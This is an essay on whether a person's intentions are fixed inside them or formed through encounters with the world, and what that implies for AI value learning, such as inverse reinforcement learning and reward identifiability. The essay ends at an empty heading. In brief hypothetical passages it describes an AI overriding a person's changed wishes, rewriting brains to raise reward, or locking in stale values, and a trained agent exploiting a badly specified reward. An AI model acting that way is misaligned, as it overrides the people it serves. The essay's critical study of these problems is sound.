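# Are a Person's Intentions Fixed Inside Them or Formed Through Interaction with the World? Consequences for Value Learning

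## The question and the terms it needs

People's aims change over a lifetime, and philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what this change is. One account is that a person gradually discovers aims they had all along, while another is that the world supplies part of what they come to want. The disagreement matters in practice because some researchers hope to build AI that works out what to do by examining people, and such a system has to examine them at a particular time.

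Suppose a laboratory makes a complete record of the body and brain of a 20-year-old woman named Ines, who intends to become a judge and wants no children. At 50, she runs a village school and has two children. An AI with wide powers over her money, her medical care and the work open to her then consults the record to decide what to do for her. Even if the record was accurate when it was made, the AI may put a good deal of effort into helping her become a judge.

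A snapshot is a complete record of the physical state of a person, or of some other bounded region, at one moment. An intention is a commitment to an aim or course of action, and in this debate the word also covers the broad aims by which a person directs their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account, on which someone can want a thing above all else and still not have settled on doing it. For Bratman, an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and provides a basis for reasoning about means. It is also usually partial, and people fill in their plans as circumstances arise. Ines at 20 has no view on which court she wants to sit in or what she would give up to get there, so a perfect record of her plans would have gaps even if she never changed her mind. Most philosophers of action treat an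 intention as a state of mind, which a snapshot could in principle capture. A minority, following Elizabeth Anscombe, treat intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it, which a record of a single moment seems poorly suited to capture.

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what is worth wanting or doing. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, borrow a narrower definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. Someone who picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow a close conversation, but only the wish for closeness reflects something they cherish. A preference is only a ranking of one option over another, shown in what people choose or report, and it can change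 as soon as they learn of a new option.

Writers on this question often treat intentions and values as one thing, partly out of habit. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "we really desire", that a later set of AI principles included alignment with human values, and that a well-known research agenda referred to the user's intentions. These formulations sound alike but differ a good deal. A better reason for grouping intentions and values is that they tend to agree in the commitments that shape a whole life. A woman who commits herself to teaching, for example, has generally also come to judge that teaching is worth a life. The two can conflict, as when a smoker is convinced that he ought to quit but decides to carry on, though such conflicts are less common among deeper commitments.

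Developers mostly work with preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers a common way of training language models, places human preferences at the centre of the process, as both the thing to model and the source of the data. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to bad circumstances.

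### Three questions about one scan

Three questions about Ines are easy to confuse. The first is whether her present intention to be a judge depends only on what is inside her body. The second is where the information that will determine her intentions at 50 is located. The third is whether the AI should be guided by the aims she has as a young woman or the ones she will have when she is older.

An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Ines's brain at 20 could contain the whole of her present ambition but nothing about the headteacher who, eleven years later, will persuade her to cover a class for a term. Even perfect foresight would not settle whose aims should count. If the scan allowed someone to predict that she will become addicted to gambling at 40, Ines at 20 could reasonably ask the AI not to serve that desire. Gabriel makes the general point using the distinction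 between facts and values, arguing that no study of what people choose and believe, however thorough, establishes what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken.

The origin of a person's values is also distinct from their present location. People who say that values come from interaction with the world often mean that upbringing shapes them, which is plainly true. But if Ines got her respect for courts from her grandmother, who has since died, that respect is now in Ines's brain, and a good enough scan would detect it without any information about its origin. Evidence that family, language and culture shape values is therefore not evidence against scanning an adult to find them. It may be a reason to distrust what the scan finds, but that concerns the values' authority rather than their location. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have learned from hard lives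 to want little, and a faithful record of such a person's values would include that damage.

Only formation that has not yet happened threatens the snapshot. Write $s_t$ for the state of Ines's body and brain at age $t$, and $e_t$ for everything that reaches her from outside during the following year. Her state a year later is then

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, e_t),$$

where $F$ stands for whatever laws govern the change. The scan supplies $s_{20}$. Her state at 50 depends as well on $e_{20}$ through $e_{49}$, thirty years of events that lie outside the record. This much is physics, and nobody disputes it. The dispute is over how far her intentions depend on those events. They might come out nearly the same under any ordinary history, in the way that her blood group will, or they might differ widely with the people she happens to meet. The length of the gap matters too: a scan from this morning is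 a fair guide to this afternoon.

Observers cannot always tell whether a person held a value before an interaction. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what mattered to them in particular situations, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion. Participants said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. The interview may have uncovered values they already held or helped to form new ones, and their reports are consistent with either explanation.

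### Learning values from what people do

Value learning means building an AI that works out its goals from evidence about people, instead of having its designers write them down. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the usual motive: human values are too complicated to program by hand, and philosophers cannot even agree on how to paraphrase a word like "happiness". He also separates final values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which serve some further end. The chess program AlphaZero learned to protect its queen only as a means of winning, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. The same distinction applies to Ines. If she wanted to be a judge in order to help people who had been treated unfairly, and she runs the school for the same reason, then her plans changed but her final value did not. In that case, an AI that identified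 her final value from the scan might serve her well at 50.

Petersen sets out an argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that final values cannot be learned. Learning means correcting oneself against a standard, so if someone corrects a supposedly final value against a further standard, that further standard was the final value. Petersen is writing about machines, but the reasoning would also apply to people. Either Ines's move to the classroom served an older aim, which was already there to scan, or it was a change like one caused by a blow to the head, which would not count as learning. Petersen tries to avoid this conclusion by proposing that a final value could be learned if it were a blend of many simpler ones.

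The usual picture of value learning nevertheless has a fixed target. Petersen reports an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's goal is to realise whatever values its maker has described in an envelope. As the machine studies its maker, it revises its guess about the contents, but its goal stays the same. This works if the maker has finished describing their values, but Ines, at 20, may not have.

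A classic method for making such guesses is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for the actions that bring the most reward.

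Suppose that every Sunday Ines can either visit her father or revise for an exam, and she always visits. A machine might explain her choice by assigning a reward of 1 to visiting and 0 to revising, but 10 and 3 explain it equally well. So do 0 and 0, since someone who values both options equally has no reason not to visit. Amin and Singh (2016) list these sources of ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, along with a less trivial one, that two really different reward functions may recommend the same actions in the situations observed. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ranking. Watching Ines choose in many other settings would narrow down much of the rest.

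All of that assumes that Ines does what she values most, but real people procrastinate, follow habits and give in to pressure. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It treats behaviour as the product of two hidden things, a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns rewards into actions. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in each situation, the observer has to find a pair for which $p(R) = \pi$. Many such pairs fit what Ines does on Sundays.

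| Reward for visiting | Reward for revising | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Visits |
| 0 | 0 | Visits, whatever the rewards | Visits |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Visits |
| 0 | 1 | Gives in to family pressure | Visits |

The last row describes an ordinary person, and an AI that mistook her for the woman in the first row would keep sending her to her father's house against her wishes.

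Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores rewards and always outputs that policy. More observation does not help, because they already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. A wrong guess about the reward function can lead to high regret, which is the gap between the best total reward obtainable and what the AI's own policy obtains. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy the AI adopts, some reward function it cannot rule out gives it at least half of the worst regret possible.

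The paper's main contribution is an argument that choosing the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Anyone who has a pair can get the policy from it in one easy step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three rows of the table are close to this minimum because they need little beyond the policy, while a believable account of Ines, with her guilt and short-sightedness, takes a longer program. Reversing the sign of every reward and the direction of the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so any sensible account has an almost equally simple counterpart in which she wants the exact opposite. The argument is partly informal, because it depends on describing the pairs in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define,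 and one could rig a language to make the true account the shortest. Still, the paper seems right to conclude that, in practice, the observer has to bring assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because behaviour alone cannot supply them. People routinely make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them.

Asking people for their judgements, as well as watching them, only partly removes the difficulty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of data, including people's comparisons between two courses of action. Several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts all reward functions into groups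 whose members produce identical evidence. The learner can find the right group but may settle on any member of it. Every method that learns from people's judgements assumes some model of how they form preferences, so *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one can influence people to express preferences that fit the model.

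These theorems concern behaviour and reports, and a snapshot of someone's brain would contain far more. With a full record of Ines's brain, someone could presumably check whether she weighs the exam at all on Sundays, and rule out a row or two of the table. They would still have to decide which physical processes count as her values and which as habit or confusion. Petersen doubts that inspecting a system's physical state is typically enough to determine what it values. *The AI is the model*, an essay on value learning, goes further and denies that a human body has a single true utility function (roughly, a reward function over whole histories of the world). A wish to go to the gym appears only in a description that already contains a person and a gym, and there is no uniquely correct level at which to describe a collection of atoms. This difficulty in reading the record would remain even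 if Ines never changed her mind. Someone who could read the record perfectly would still not know how the next thirty years will change her.

### Four views

Writers take roughly four positions. Some hold that a person's values are already inside them and later experience only uncovers them, so a good enough scan at 20 would still serve at 50. Others hold that encounters with the world form even the deepest intentions, and that some of the information is still out in the world on the day of the scan. A third group doubts that the scan captures even the intentions Ines has that day, because they accept content externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A fourth group concedes that the scan doesn't contain the aims Ines will have at 50. They look in it for the rule by which she would respond to each possible course of experience, which an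 AI might use to work out what she would come to want.

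## The view that a person's values are already inside them

Someone who expects a scan of Ines at 20 to serve her at 50 can defend that view with three arguments. The causal argument is that things can move her only through her body and brain, so whatever moves her must be in there. The fixed-core argument is that when she gave up the law for a school, she changed how she pursued an end she had all along. The present-standard argument is that however much her aims change, she has only her present values to judge whether a change is good or bad. People tend to treat these as one argument, though someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

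### The causal argument

Suppose Ines gets up early to finish her application to law school. Her grandmother's stories and the prestige of the courts helped lead her to do this, but they can affect what she does now only through the traces they left in her nervous system. An exact physical copy of her, at the same desk on the same morning, would be just as likely to finish the application. So if her intention makes any difference to what she does, it must be part of her physical state or depend only on it.

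The argument depends on the premise that intentions cause actions, which many philosophers once denied. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, when the American philosopher Donald Davidson took up the question in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that a reason could not be a cause. On their view, Gilbert's decision to propose to Gertrude could explain why he knelt without being a cause of his kneeling. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it because of that reason. Ines may want to please her grandmother and know that applying would please her, yet apply only for the salary. Davidson saw no better way to distinguish the reason she acted on from the other than to call it the cause of her action, and his view became dominant.

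He did not at first count intentions among the causes of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1963 that mentioning the intention behind an action only redescribes it in terms of a desire and a belief. That left out people who intend to do something but have not started, such as a reviewer who has yet to open the book. By 1978 he accepted this "pure intending" and came to treat an intention as a state of mind, as most philosophers of action now do. This fits the snapshot, because at 20 most of Ines's plan to be a judge is still pure intending.

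Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people form such intentions instead of deciding everything at the last moment. They may not have time to deliberate when the moment comes, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Intentions can serve these purposes only if people do not keep reconsidering them. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to follow once the beliefs behind it prove wrong. Bratman replies with the case of someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds, on arriving, that the tickets cost more than expected. If they reconsidered, they might choose the concert, but reconsidering would also take time and upset other plans, which may outweigh the gain. It can then be reasonable to continue, out of habit, with a plan that they would drop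 if they reconsidered it.

Stability of this kind is some reason to expect today's scan to be a fair guide to next month, but much less reason to trust it over thirty years. In this analysis, Bratman lets only the person's beliefs change between making the plan and carrying it out, and assumes that what they want for its own sake stays the same. His reason for sticking to a plan is also largely the effort of thinking again, and an AI that could do the thinking for Ines would spare her much of that effort.

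Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, looks beyond intentions and proposes what a value might be in the brain. He borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning between reward, which arrives at a particular moment, and value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from some situation onward. In the usual notation, the value of a situation $s$ to an agent following policy $\pi$ is

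$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, \pi\right],$$

where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards that follow, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what might happen, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. No creature can learn this number separately for every situation it might meet, so it needs concepts that group together situations with similar prospects. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts of this sort. They abstract over situations that brought rewards in the past, they carry a good or bad feeling, and people come to prize them for their own sake, even if the original reward stops. On this account Ines's respect for the courts is a concept with a warm feeling attached, which may have begun with her grandmother's approval and no longer needs it.

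Sotala's evidence is suggestive. A DeepMind program that taught itself to play Atari games came to represent positions in *Space Invaders* as similar when they had similar value, even if they looked different. Rats normally dislike intense salt, but rats deprived of salt start to want it before they have tasted it in that condition, as one would expect if their brains recompute value from the body's needs. Sotala concedes that his proposal is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and that the brain may contain several reward-learning systems. Wanting and liking also depend on distinct neural processes, and he ties values to liking because he suspects that wanting without liking is closer to compulsion.

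If Sotala is right, values are physically present in a person but can still change, because new rewards revise the estimates. A good year of covering classes could make the idea of a classroom as appealing as the idea of a court was at 20. One of his tests for any theory of human values is whether it can model such changes.

Brain imaging has so far located values only coarsely. In *Neural coding of human values is underpinned by brain areas*, Leszkowicz, Maio and colleagues scanned 23 people in Cardiff while they considered 50 values, such as honesty, wealth and obedience, and rated each as a guiding principle. Values concerned with the good of other people or the environment were associated with more activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, than values concerned with power, achievement and pleasure. The researchers detected no difference between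 values of novelty and independence and values of tradition and security. They compared kinds of value across the whole group and deliberately set aside which values each participant preferred, so the study is far from showing that a scan can reveal whether a particular person prizes fairness.

The causal argument seems broadly right about what moves Ines today, though content externalists doubt that it covers the whole of her intention. But it does not follow that anyone could read what moves her. Davidson insisted that reasons are causes, yet he denied that talk of reasons could ever yield laws exact enough for reliable prediction. He thought the exact laws might be stated in neurological or chemical terms, without words like "want".

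A scan would also find causes of behaviour that are not values. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines being struck by a desire to kill his beloved son. The desire is real, but he recoils from it and denies that it gives him even a weak reason to act. For Frankfurt, a desire counts as what someone really wants only if they accept it as something to act on. Whether they accept it is another fact about their mind, so the causal argument still holds, but the record would have to include which of her desires Ines accepts as well as the desires themselves.

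None of this supports predictions very far into the future, because the record doesn't include the headteacher or anyone else Ines has yet to meet. To predict her values at 50 from a scan at 20, a defender of the scan needs something in her that stays the same between those ages.

### The fixed-core argument

Ines's work in the law and at the school may have served the same final value, helping people who had been treated unfairly. Or she may always have wanted to teach and only found out when somebody put her in front of a class. Either way, she already had the aim at 20, and a scan could have found it.

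Frankfurt gives this idea a philosophical basis. He denies that anything is important independently of people's attitudes to it. He still thinks people can be mistaken about what to care about, because the right answer depends on "a reality that is within ourselves". This reality consists of what he calls volitional necessities, the things a person cannot help caring about and the acts they cannot bring themselves to perform. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, an essay on addiction, cites his example of Martin Luther, who declared "Here I stand; I can do no other". It was logically and physically possible for Luther to recant, but he could not will it.

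Some of these necessities seem fixed. Frankfurt lists staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and chronic suffering, having some contact with other people and escaping endless boredom, and he holds that they are part of human nature from the start. But nearly everyone has them, so an AI could assume that Ines does before meeting her and would learn little by finding them in a scan. They are also as compatible with a courtroom as with a school. Frankfurt says that people develop their more detailed interests and ambitions in response to their experience.

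The necessities that set one person apart from another come from love, which for Frankfurt can be love of a person, an ideal or a tradition. Love is involuntary in that nobody can start or stop it just by deciding to, but that does not mean it was always there. Frankfurt thinks almost anything can cause love, and one of his main examples is parents' love for their children. Ines cannot help loving her children at 50, but at 20 she had none and wanted none. Luther, too, had not yet taken his stand at 20, when he was a student whose father wanted him to be a lawyer.

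Frankfurt gives another reason to think that people discover their deepest concerns. He argues that if there were no limits on what someone could care about, their decisions would be arbitrary and their will too empty to be their own. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this, arguing that people can form concerns that are fully their own even when they were free to form others. If that is right, some of Ines's deepest commitments may not have been settled until she made them.

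Many people nonetheless feel that they have found out what they wanted all along. Psychologists and philosophers who study this feeling, including George Newman and Joshua Knobe, have found that people readily believe in a "true self" beneath someone's behaviour and tend to place in it whatever they themselves think good. They are more inclined to say that a neglectful father who becomes devoted has shown who he really was than to say it of a devoted father who becomes neglectful. Observers with different politics can disagree about which of a man's conflicting impulses is the real him. These findings are good evidence of how people judge each other but poor evidence that a true self exists, because observers whose judgements vary with their own values are probably not detecting something in the person they observe. The findings don't rule out a true self either. Leszkowicz and colleagues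 link their results to the "core self", but by this they mean brain regions involved in thinking about oneself, which could be just as active when the person thinks about different values thirty years later.

A more basic difficulty is that a fixed core is easier to defend the more vaguely it is described. Petersen discusses Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who ends the story generous. One could say that Scrooge gave up the final goal of hoarding wealth for that of spreading good cheer, or that he wanted his own happiness throughout and changed his mind about how to get it. Petersen counts both as learning, since he thinks people can learn a final end by making a vague one more precise. But the second description is a problem for the snapshot, because "happiness" fits Scrooge before and after, and would have fitted him equally well if he had become a monk or a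 gambler. If no possible life could count against the claim, we learn little about Scrooge from it, and an AI with only this information could not determine whether to bring him gold or company.

A defender of this view can make it testable by naming a person's goal in advance. "Ines wants to protect people from unfair treatment" rules out some lives, such as one spent tricking tenants out of their homes. Someone could write it down when she is 20 and check when she is 50 whether it turned out to be true or false. Research on the heritability and stability of values bears on how often such forecasts would come true.

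Even a specific and constant core of values might not determine a person's choices. Petersen tells the story of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. To simplify the case, Petersen invents scores for three things Raiffa might have cared about.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

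With equal weights, Columbia wins by 20 to 19. If research, comfort and culture have weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, and if those weights are reversed, Columbia wins by 73 to 58. So a scan could detect all three values in Raiffa, and correctly predict that he would never lose them, without showing which university he would choose. The real Raiffa and his wife scored and weighed ten objectives, then lived for a week as though they had made the decision, to see how they slept. That week may have revealed weights they already had, or they may have formed the weights during it.

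### The present-standard argument

Suppose Ines's aims really do change. She can only judge whether the change is an improvement or a corruption by the standard she holds now. In an example usually credited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows that if he takes it he will kill, and that he will be glad of it afterwards. He refuses because he judges by his current values, and the satisfaction he would feel later does not count in favour of the killings.

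The argument appeals to anyone designing a powerful AI, because a machine that gave full weight to what people approve of afterwards could justify almost any change to them by making the change thorough enough. Sotala wants his value learner to check, before it acts, whether the person would approve given their existing values. If the person would object to having their brain rewritten to give them more reward, the learner must not do it. He would let it nudge people towards new values, but only in directions they would endorse given their current ones.

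Frankfurt argues that people can work out what is important only by starting from what they already care about. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since some differences are trivial. But to recognise an important difference, a person must already be able to tell what is important. Frankfurt concludes that this regress can stop only at what the person does in fact care about. Someone who put aside all their convictions to assess them neutrally would have nothing to assess them with. Philosophers who believe in values independent of anyone's attitudes reject that conclusion and can say that Ines at 20 is wrong by a standard outside her, though she would still have to use the judgement she has to find that standard.

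Yet people with terrible values can reason the same way. A murderer could use Gandhi's argument to refuse a pill that would make him gentle, and Scrooge could have used it to refuse the ghosts. Gandhi's refusal seems wise to us because we already approve of his values, which the argument does nothing to justify. An AI that held everyone to their present standards would keep Scrooge a miser as well as keeping Gandhi peaceful. Sotala warns against "value lock-in", in which an AI learns one set of values and keeps enforcing it after people's values have changed.

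A defender can soften this, because people's present values include views about how they would like to change. Ines at 20 may want to grow wiser and to listen to people who know more than she does. Frankfurt says that his account could easily include what people *would* care about if they were properly acquainted with it. That leaves room for a good deal of growth, but Ines can knowingly approve only the changes she can roughly picture. Gandhi knows what the pill does, whereas Ines has no idea what it is like to run a school or bring up a child. If an AI judged possible changes by her firm wish for no children, it would steer her away from the family she later loves.

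The present values Gandhi consults are the ones he holds when someone offers him the pill. By the same rule, Ines at 50 should consult the values she holds at 50, and a record from thirty years earlier has no special authority over her. The argument therefore supports asking people repeatedly what they value more than it supports relying on a snapshot. An old record is still useful if the AI has helped to change Ines, because her approval at 50 is then partly the AI's doing, and the record preserves what she valued before the AI began to influence her.

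## The argument that intentions are formed by encounters with the world

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher who used to build robots, would not trust any scheme that looked for his true intentions in his present body and brain. He expects his later intentions to depend on what he encounters, and some of the information about them is outside him today. If the same is true of Ines, the scan made when she was 20 lacks some of the information about her later intentions, and no analysis of the scan could recover it. Flint makes his case in two online essays. In one, he asks where in the world an AI could find the information it needs to do good, and in the other, he describes how his own aims have changed.

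### Choosing what to examine

Nobody has a satisfactory account of what is truly beneficial, and many researchers hope to build a beneficial AI without one by having the AI learn from people what to aim at. Flint calls such systems extraction-oriented. An extraction scheme is any plan in which an AI examines one part of the world and uses what it finds to act on the whole. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, that part is one person's behaviour. An extraction scheme could also have the AI examine a whole society, copy people's behaviour instead of inferring rewards, or settle for a good enough result. Simulating Ines's brain and questioning the simulation would count too.

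Flint asks why anyone would want a machine to pursue values that a person is already pursuing. He answers that the machine may be much more powerful, so it could act on those values faster and more widely. But that power also makes mistakes more serious. A friend choosing a birthday present for Ines needs only a rough idea of her aims, but an AI that will reshape a society needs guidance that would still lead to a good world if the AI followed it faithfully.

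Flint explores where such guidance might be found by imagining a closed physical system, a rainforest where people live among many other species. A designer plans to put a powerful AI into it to reduce disease, violence and ecological damage, and to help the whole forest flourish. The designer doesn't know how to weigh one species against another, how to measure welfare, or whether welfare is even the right thing to consider. So the designer proposes to examine some part of the forest and build the AI based on what they find.

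Suppose that part is one person's toe. The designer may study it for aeons, simulate it in other surroundings and wait for it to reach a settled view. Flint expects everyone to answer, without hearing more about the method, that the plan will fail because the information isn't in the toe. He then replaces the toe with a live rabbit. The designer could work out what the rabbit would do with more time to think, simulate many generations of its descendants, or give it a powerful computer. The aim is still to benefit the whole forest and not just its rabbits. A rabbit at least has wants and some familiarity with the forest, but few people would let the contents of a rabbit decide the forest's future. Yet many researchers propose to examine a human brain or body, and Flint asks why they expect to find the answer there.

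These examples separate the choice of region from the quality of the method. If $x_R$ is the physical configuration of the region $R$, and $g$ is everything the designer does with it, including any simulation or reflection, then the AI's guidance is $g(x_R)$. The same brain would give the AI the same guidance in two forests with different animals and diseases. Flint concludes that the whole future of the system would depend on how matter happens to be arranged in the chosen region, and that better modelling could not change this.

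That is a slight overstatement, because the AI can also respond to what it perceives once it starts work. If the designer extracts the rule "treat whichever disease is killing the most people", the AI will do different things in the two forests. But the region still determines the rule, and therefore what the AI counts as an improvement and which later evidence it considers. One can still reasonably ask whether all of that should depend on what is inside one person's head.

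### From the adult brain back to DNA

Anyone who accepts that a designer could learn a person's intentions from their adult brain must also say how far back in time the designer could go. Flint asks about the brain of a child, an unborn embryo, a strand of human DNA, a strand from one of our ape ancestors, and a strand from the first organism that had DNA. If a method works on an adult, it seems that a designer could start from the embryo, compute how it would grow up, and apply the method to the result. Most people will want to stop somewhere in this series, and they need a reason for stopping there.

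Anyone who thinks a strand of human DNA would be enough also has to accept that a toe would be, because nearly every living cell in a toe contains the person's whole genome.

Someone who defends scanning the adult brain has a good reason not to extend the claim to the embryo. Nobody could compute from an embryo alone which adult it would become. They would also have to specify a womb, food, parents, a language and other children, and different choices would produce a different adult. By 20, Ines has heard her grandmother's stories and learned what a court is, and both have left traces in her brain. Her brain therefore contains information that the embryo lacked, so it is consistent to scan her adult brain and see no point in scanning the embryo.

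But anyone who makes this defence assumes that information from the world shaped Ines for twenty years, and they have to explain why it would stop mattering on the day of the scan. To compute her development from 20 to 50, someone would have to add thirty years of events, just as they had to add a childhood to the embryo. In a comment collected in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, Flint raises a similar difficulty for anyone who hopes to model human values and then evolve the model. They have to decide where to start, what process of change is reasonable, and on what basis to decide these things. The scan might help with the basis for deciding, since Ines at 20 has opinions about how she would like to change, but it doesn't contain the events of the next thirty years.

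The world's influence on a person's aims may weaken with age. If childhood does most to form those aims and later events only adjust them, a scan at 20 would be much better than a scan at 5 and not much worse than one at 35. Only evidence about how people develop can show whether this is so, and Flint's series of ever earlier regions provides none. Someone who uses the scan only to find out how Ines would respond to events doesn't need the influence of those events to weaken with age.

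### How the information could have got there

Flint mainly demands an account of how the relevant information came to be inside the boundary, and why nothing outside it is relevant. The causal argument provides most of this account for Ines's present aims. Flint largely agrees. He finds it highly plausible that someone could extract a person's current intentions from the physical configuration of their head, but he doubts that anyone could discover there how those intentions will change.

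He puts the point by drawing a boundary around a person's left foot, then around their head, and then around their whole body. Each time he asks whether the region contains all the information that is crucial to tracing their intentions over time. In the case of Ines, the claim that it does would amount to

$$P(a_{50} \mid s_{20}, e_{20}, \dots, e_{49}) = P(a_{50} \mid s_{20}),$$

where $a_{50}$ stands for her aims at 50 and, as before, $s_{20}$ is the scan and the $e$ terms are the yearly events after it. The equation means that someone who had made the best possible forecast from the scan would have no reason to revise it after learning everything that later happened to her. Flint considers this a remarkably strong claim. One could defend it by supposing that intentions never change, so that her aims at 20 are simply her aims at 50, but he doesn't find that plausible.

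He also observes that things outside the boundary constantly affect every part of what is inside it. This is true, but it does not by itself show that Ines's intentions depend on what she encounters, because some features of a thing can survive a continual exchange with its surroundings. Her body replaces its red blood cells every few months, using material from her food, and her blood group stays the same.

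A practical scheme could also work without exact equality. Suppose the best forecast from the scan gives a 90% chance that Ines, at 50, will care about protecting people from unfair treatment, and that knowing her later history would rarely move this figure by more than a few points. The scan would then be a decent guide to that aim, even though it lacked some information. It might still be useless for predicting whether she will want children. Flint treats a person's intentions as a single thing whose course is either in the region or not, but some intentions may depend on later events much more than others.

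Flint concludes only that it is not obvious that the information is inside a person, and that anyone who plans to rely on it owes an explanation. That seems right, and the more power the AI will have, the better the explanation should be. But the information could be there even if this isn't obvious. In the 1930s, few biologists would have said it was obvious that DNA carried heredity, and many expected to find that proteins did. To show that the information is absent, Flint would need evidence that people's deepest intentions vary with what they encounter.

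### Flint's own changes of mind

The evidence he offers comes mostly from his working life. He had attended a seminar by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, on how people get machines to do what they want. Littman described a study in which people used rewards to teach a virtual dog to walk to a door without treading on flowers. Most of them rewarded the dog for walking on the path as well as for reaching the door, so the dog earns the most reward by walking back and forth on the path forever. A small penalty for each step on the path, a large one for treading on flowers and a reward at the door would have worked. The participants knew what they wanted the dog to do but conveyed it badly.

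Flint thought the talk as a whole took for granted that people have a fixed intention to convey, which he says is rarely true in engineering. In his first job after graduate school, he worked on navigation software that assumed a camera captures every pixel of a video frame at the same instant. Phone cameras capture each row slightly after the one before, and the difference mattered enough that the team had to reformulate the problem. Flint says his point covers more than mistaken assumptions like this one.

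Flint's next example gives his argument little support. He and two others founded a company to build food delivery robots, and at first they didn't realise that they had done so partly because they loved robotics. When they did, they changed some of the ways they pitched the company and hired people. Flint describes this as discovering an assumption they had been making without knowing it. A good scan of the founders might have found a love of robotics that was there from the beginning.

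The most detailed example is a wind monitor for paragliders, which he asks the reader to suppose that he is building.

| What he finds out | What he does about it |
|---|---|
| High winds knock the prototypes over | Builds a stronger frame |
| The mobile network has longer outages than he expected | Changes the code to wait longer |
| Paragliders want to know how much the wind speed varies | Changes the display |
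| He doesn't really want to build a company around the product | Keeps it as a hobby and stops pitching to funders |

Flint thinks it would be a stretch to say that he had one fixed intention all along and was struggling to communicate it. He prefers to say that each prototype gave him information that updated his intentions at the deepest level. But he could have changed the frame and the code without wanting anything new, since they are only means to an end. The change to the display is harder to classify, because someone who wanted from the start to give paragliders useful information would also have made it. Only the decision about the company clearly involves a change in what he is trying to do, and he describes that too as a discovery about what he really wants. Perhaps he never wanted to run a company and had to pitch one to notice.

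One could also say that some higher intention, such as making money, lay behind all these changes. Flint says this was not his experience working on self-driving cars at a large corporation, where he and his colleagues kept revising their intentions. He adds that he has repeatedly overturned even his ideas about what to do with his life and his hopes for life on this planet. This claim matters most to his argument, since those intentions are the most likely to be fixed if any are, but he says the least about it. He traces the wind monitor from the first prototype to the last, but doesn't describe any of these deeper changes in similar detail.

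Flint concludes that nobody could have found his current intentions by examining his younger self, because much of the information behind them was then out in the world. He calls this "introspective conjecture", since he doesn't have full access to his own inner workings. This caveat is serious, because looking inward may not tell him whether he acquired a new aim or only noticed an old one. He may also be atypical. He mentions in another comment that he wrote an essay about what he learned in a monastery about deep philosophical impasses, and people who seek out such experiences may change their aims more than most.

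He thinks an AI working with him on the wind monitor should help develop his intentions instead of trying to uncover a fixed one, which would make the AI one of the things that shape what he wants. Sarkar (2024), in *Intention Is All You Need*, disputes the idea that generative AI is a neutral vehicle for people's intentions, citing several studies that suggest it makes those intentions more alike. If that is right, a hundred hobbyists who built wind monitors with the same assistant might end up wanting more similar things than a hundred who worked alone. This would be some evidence that encounters alter intentions, at least in small matters, though it would not be a reason to use the assistant.

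### Future aims and the question of what is good

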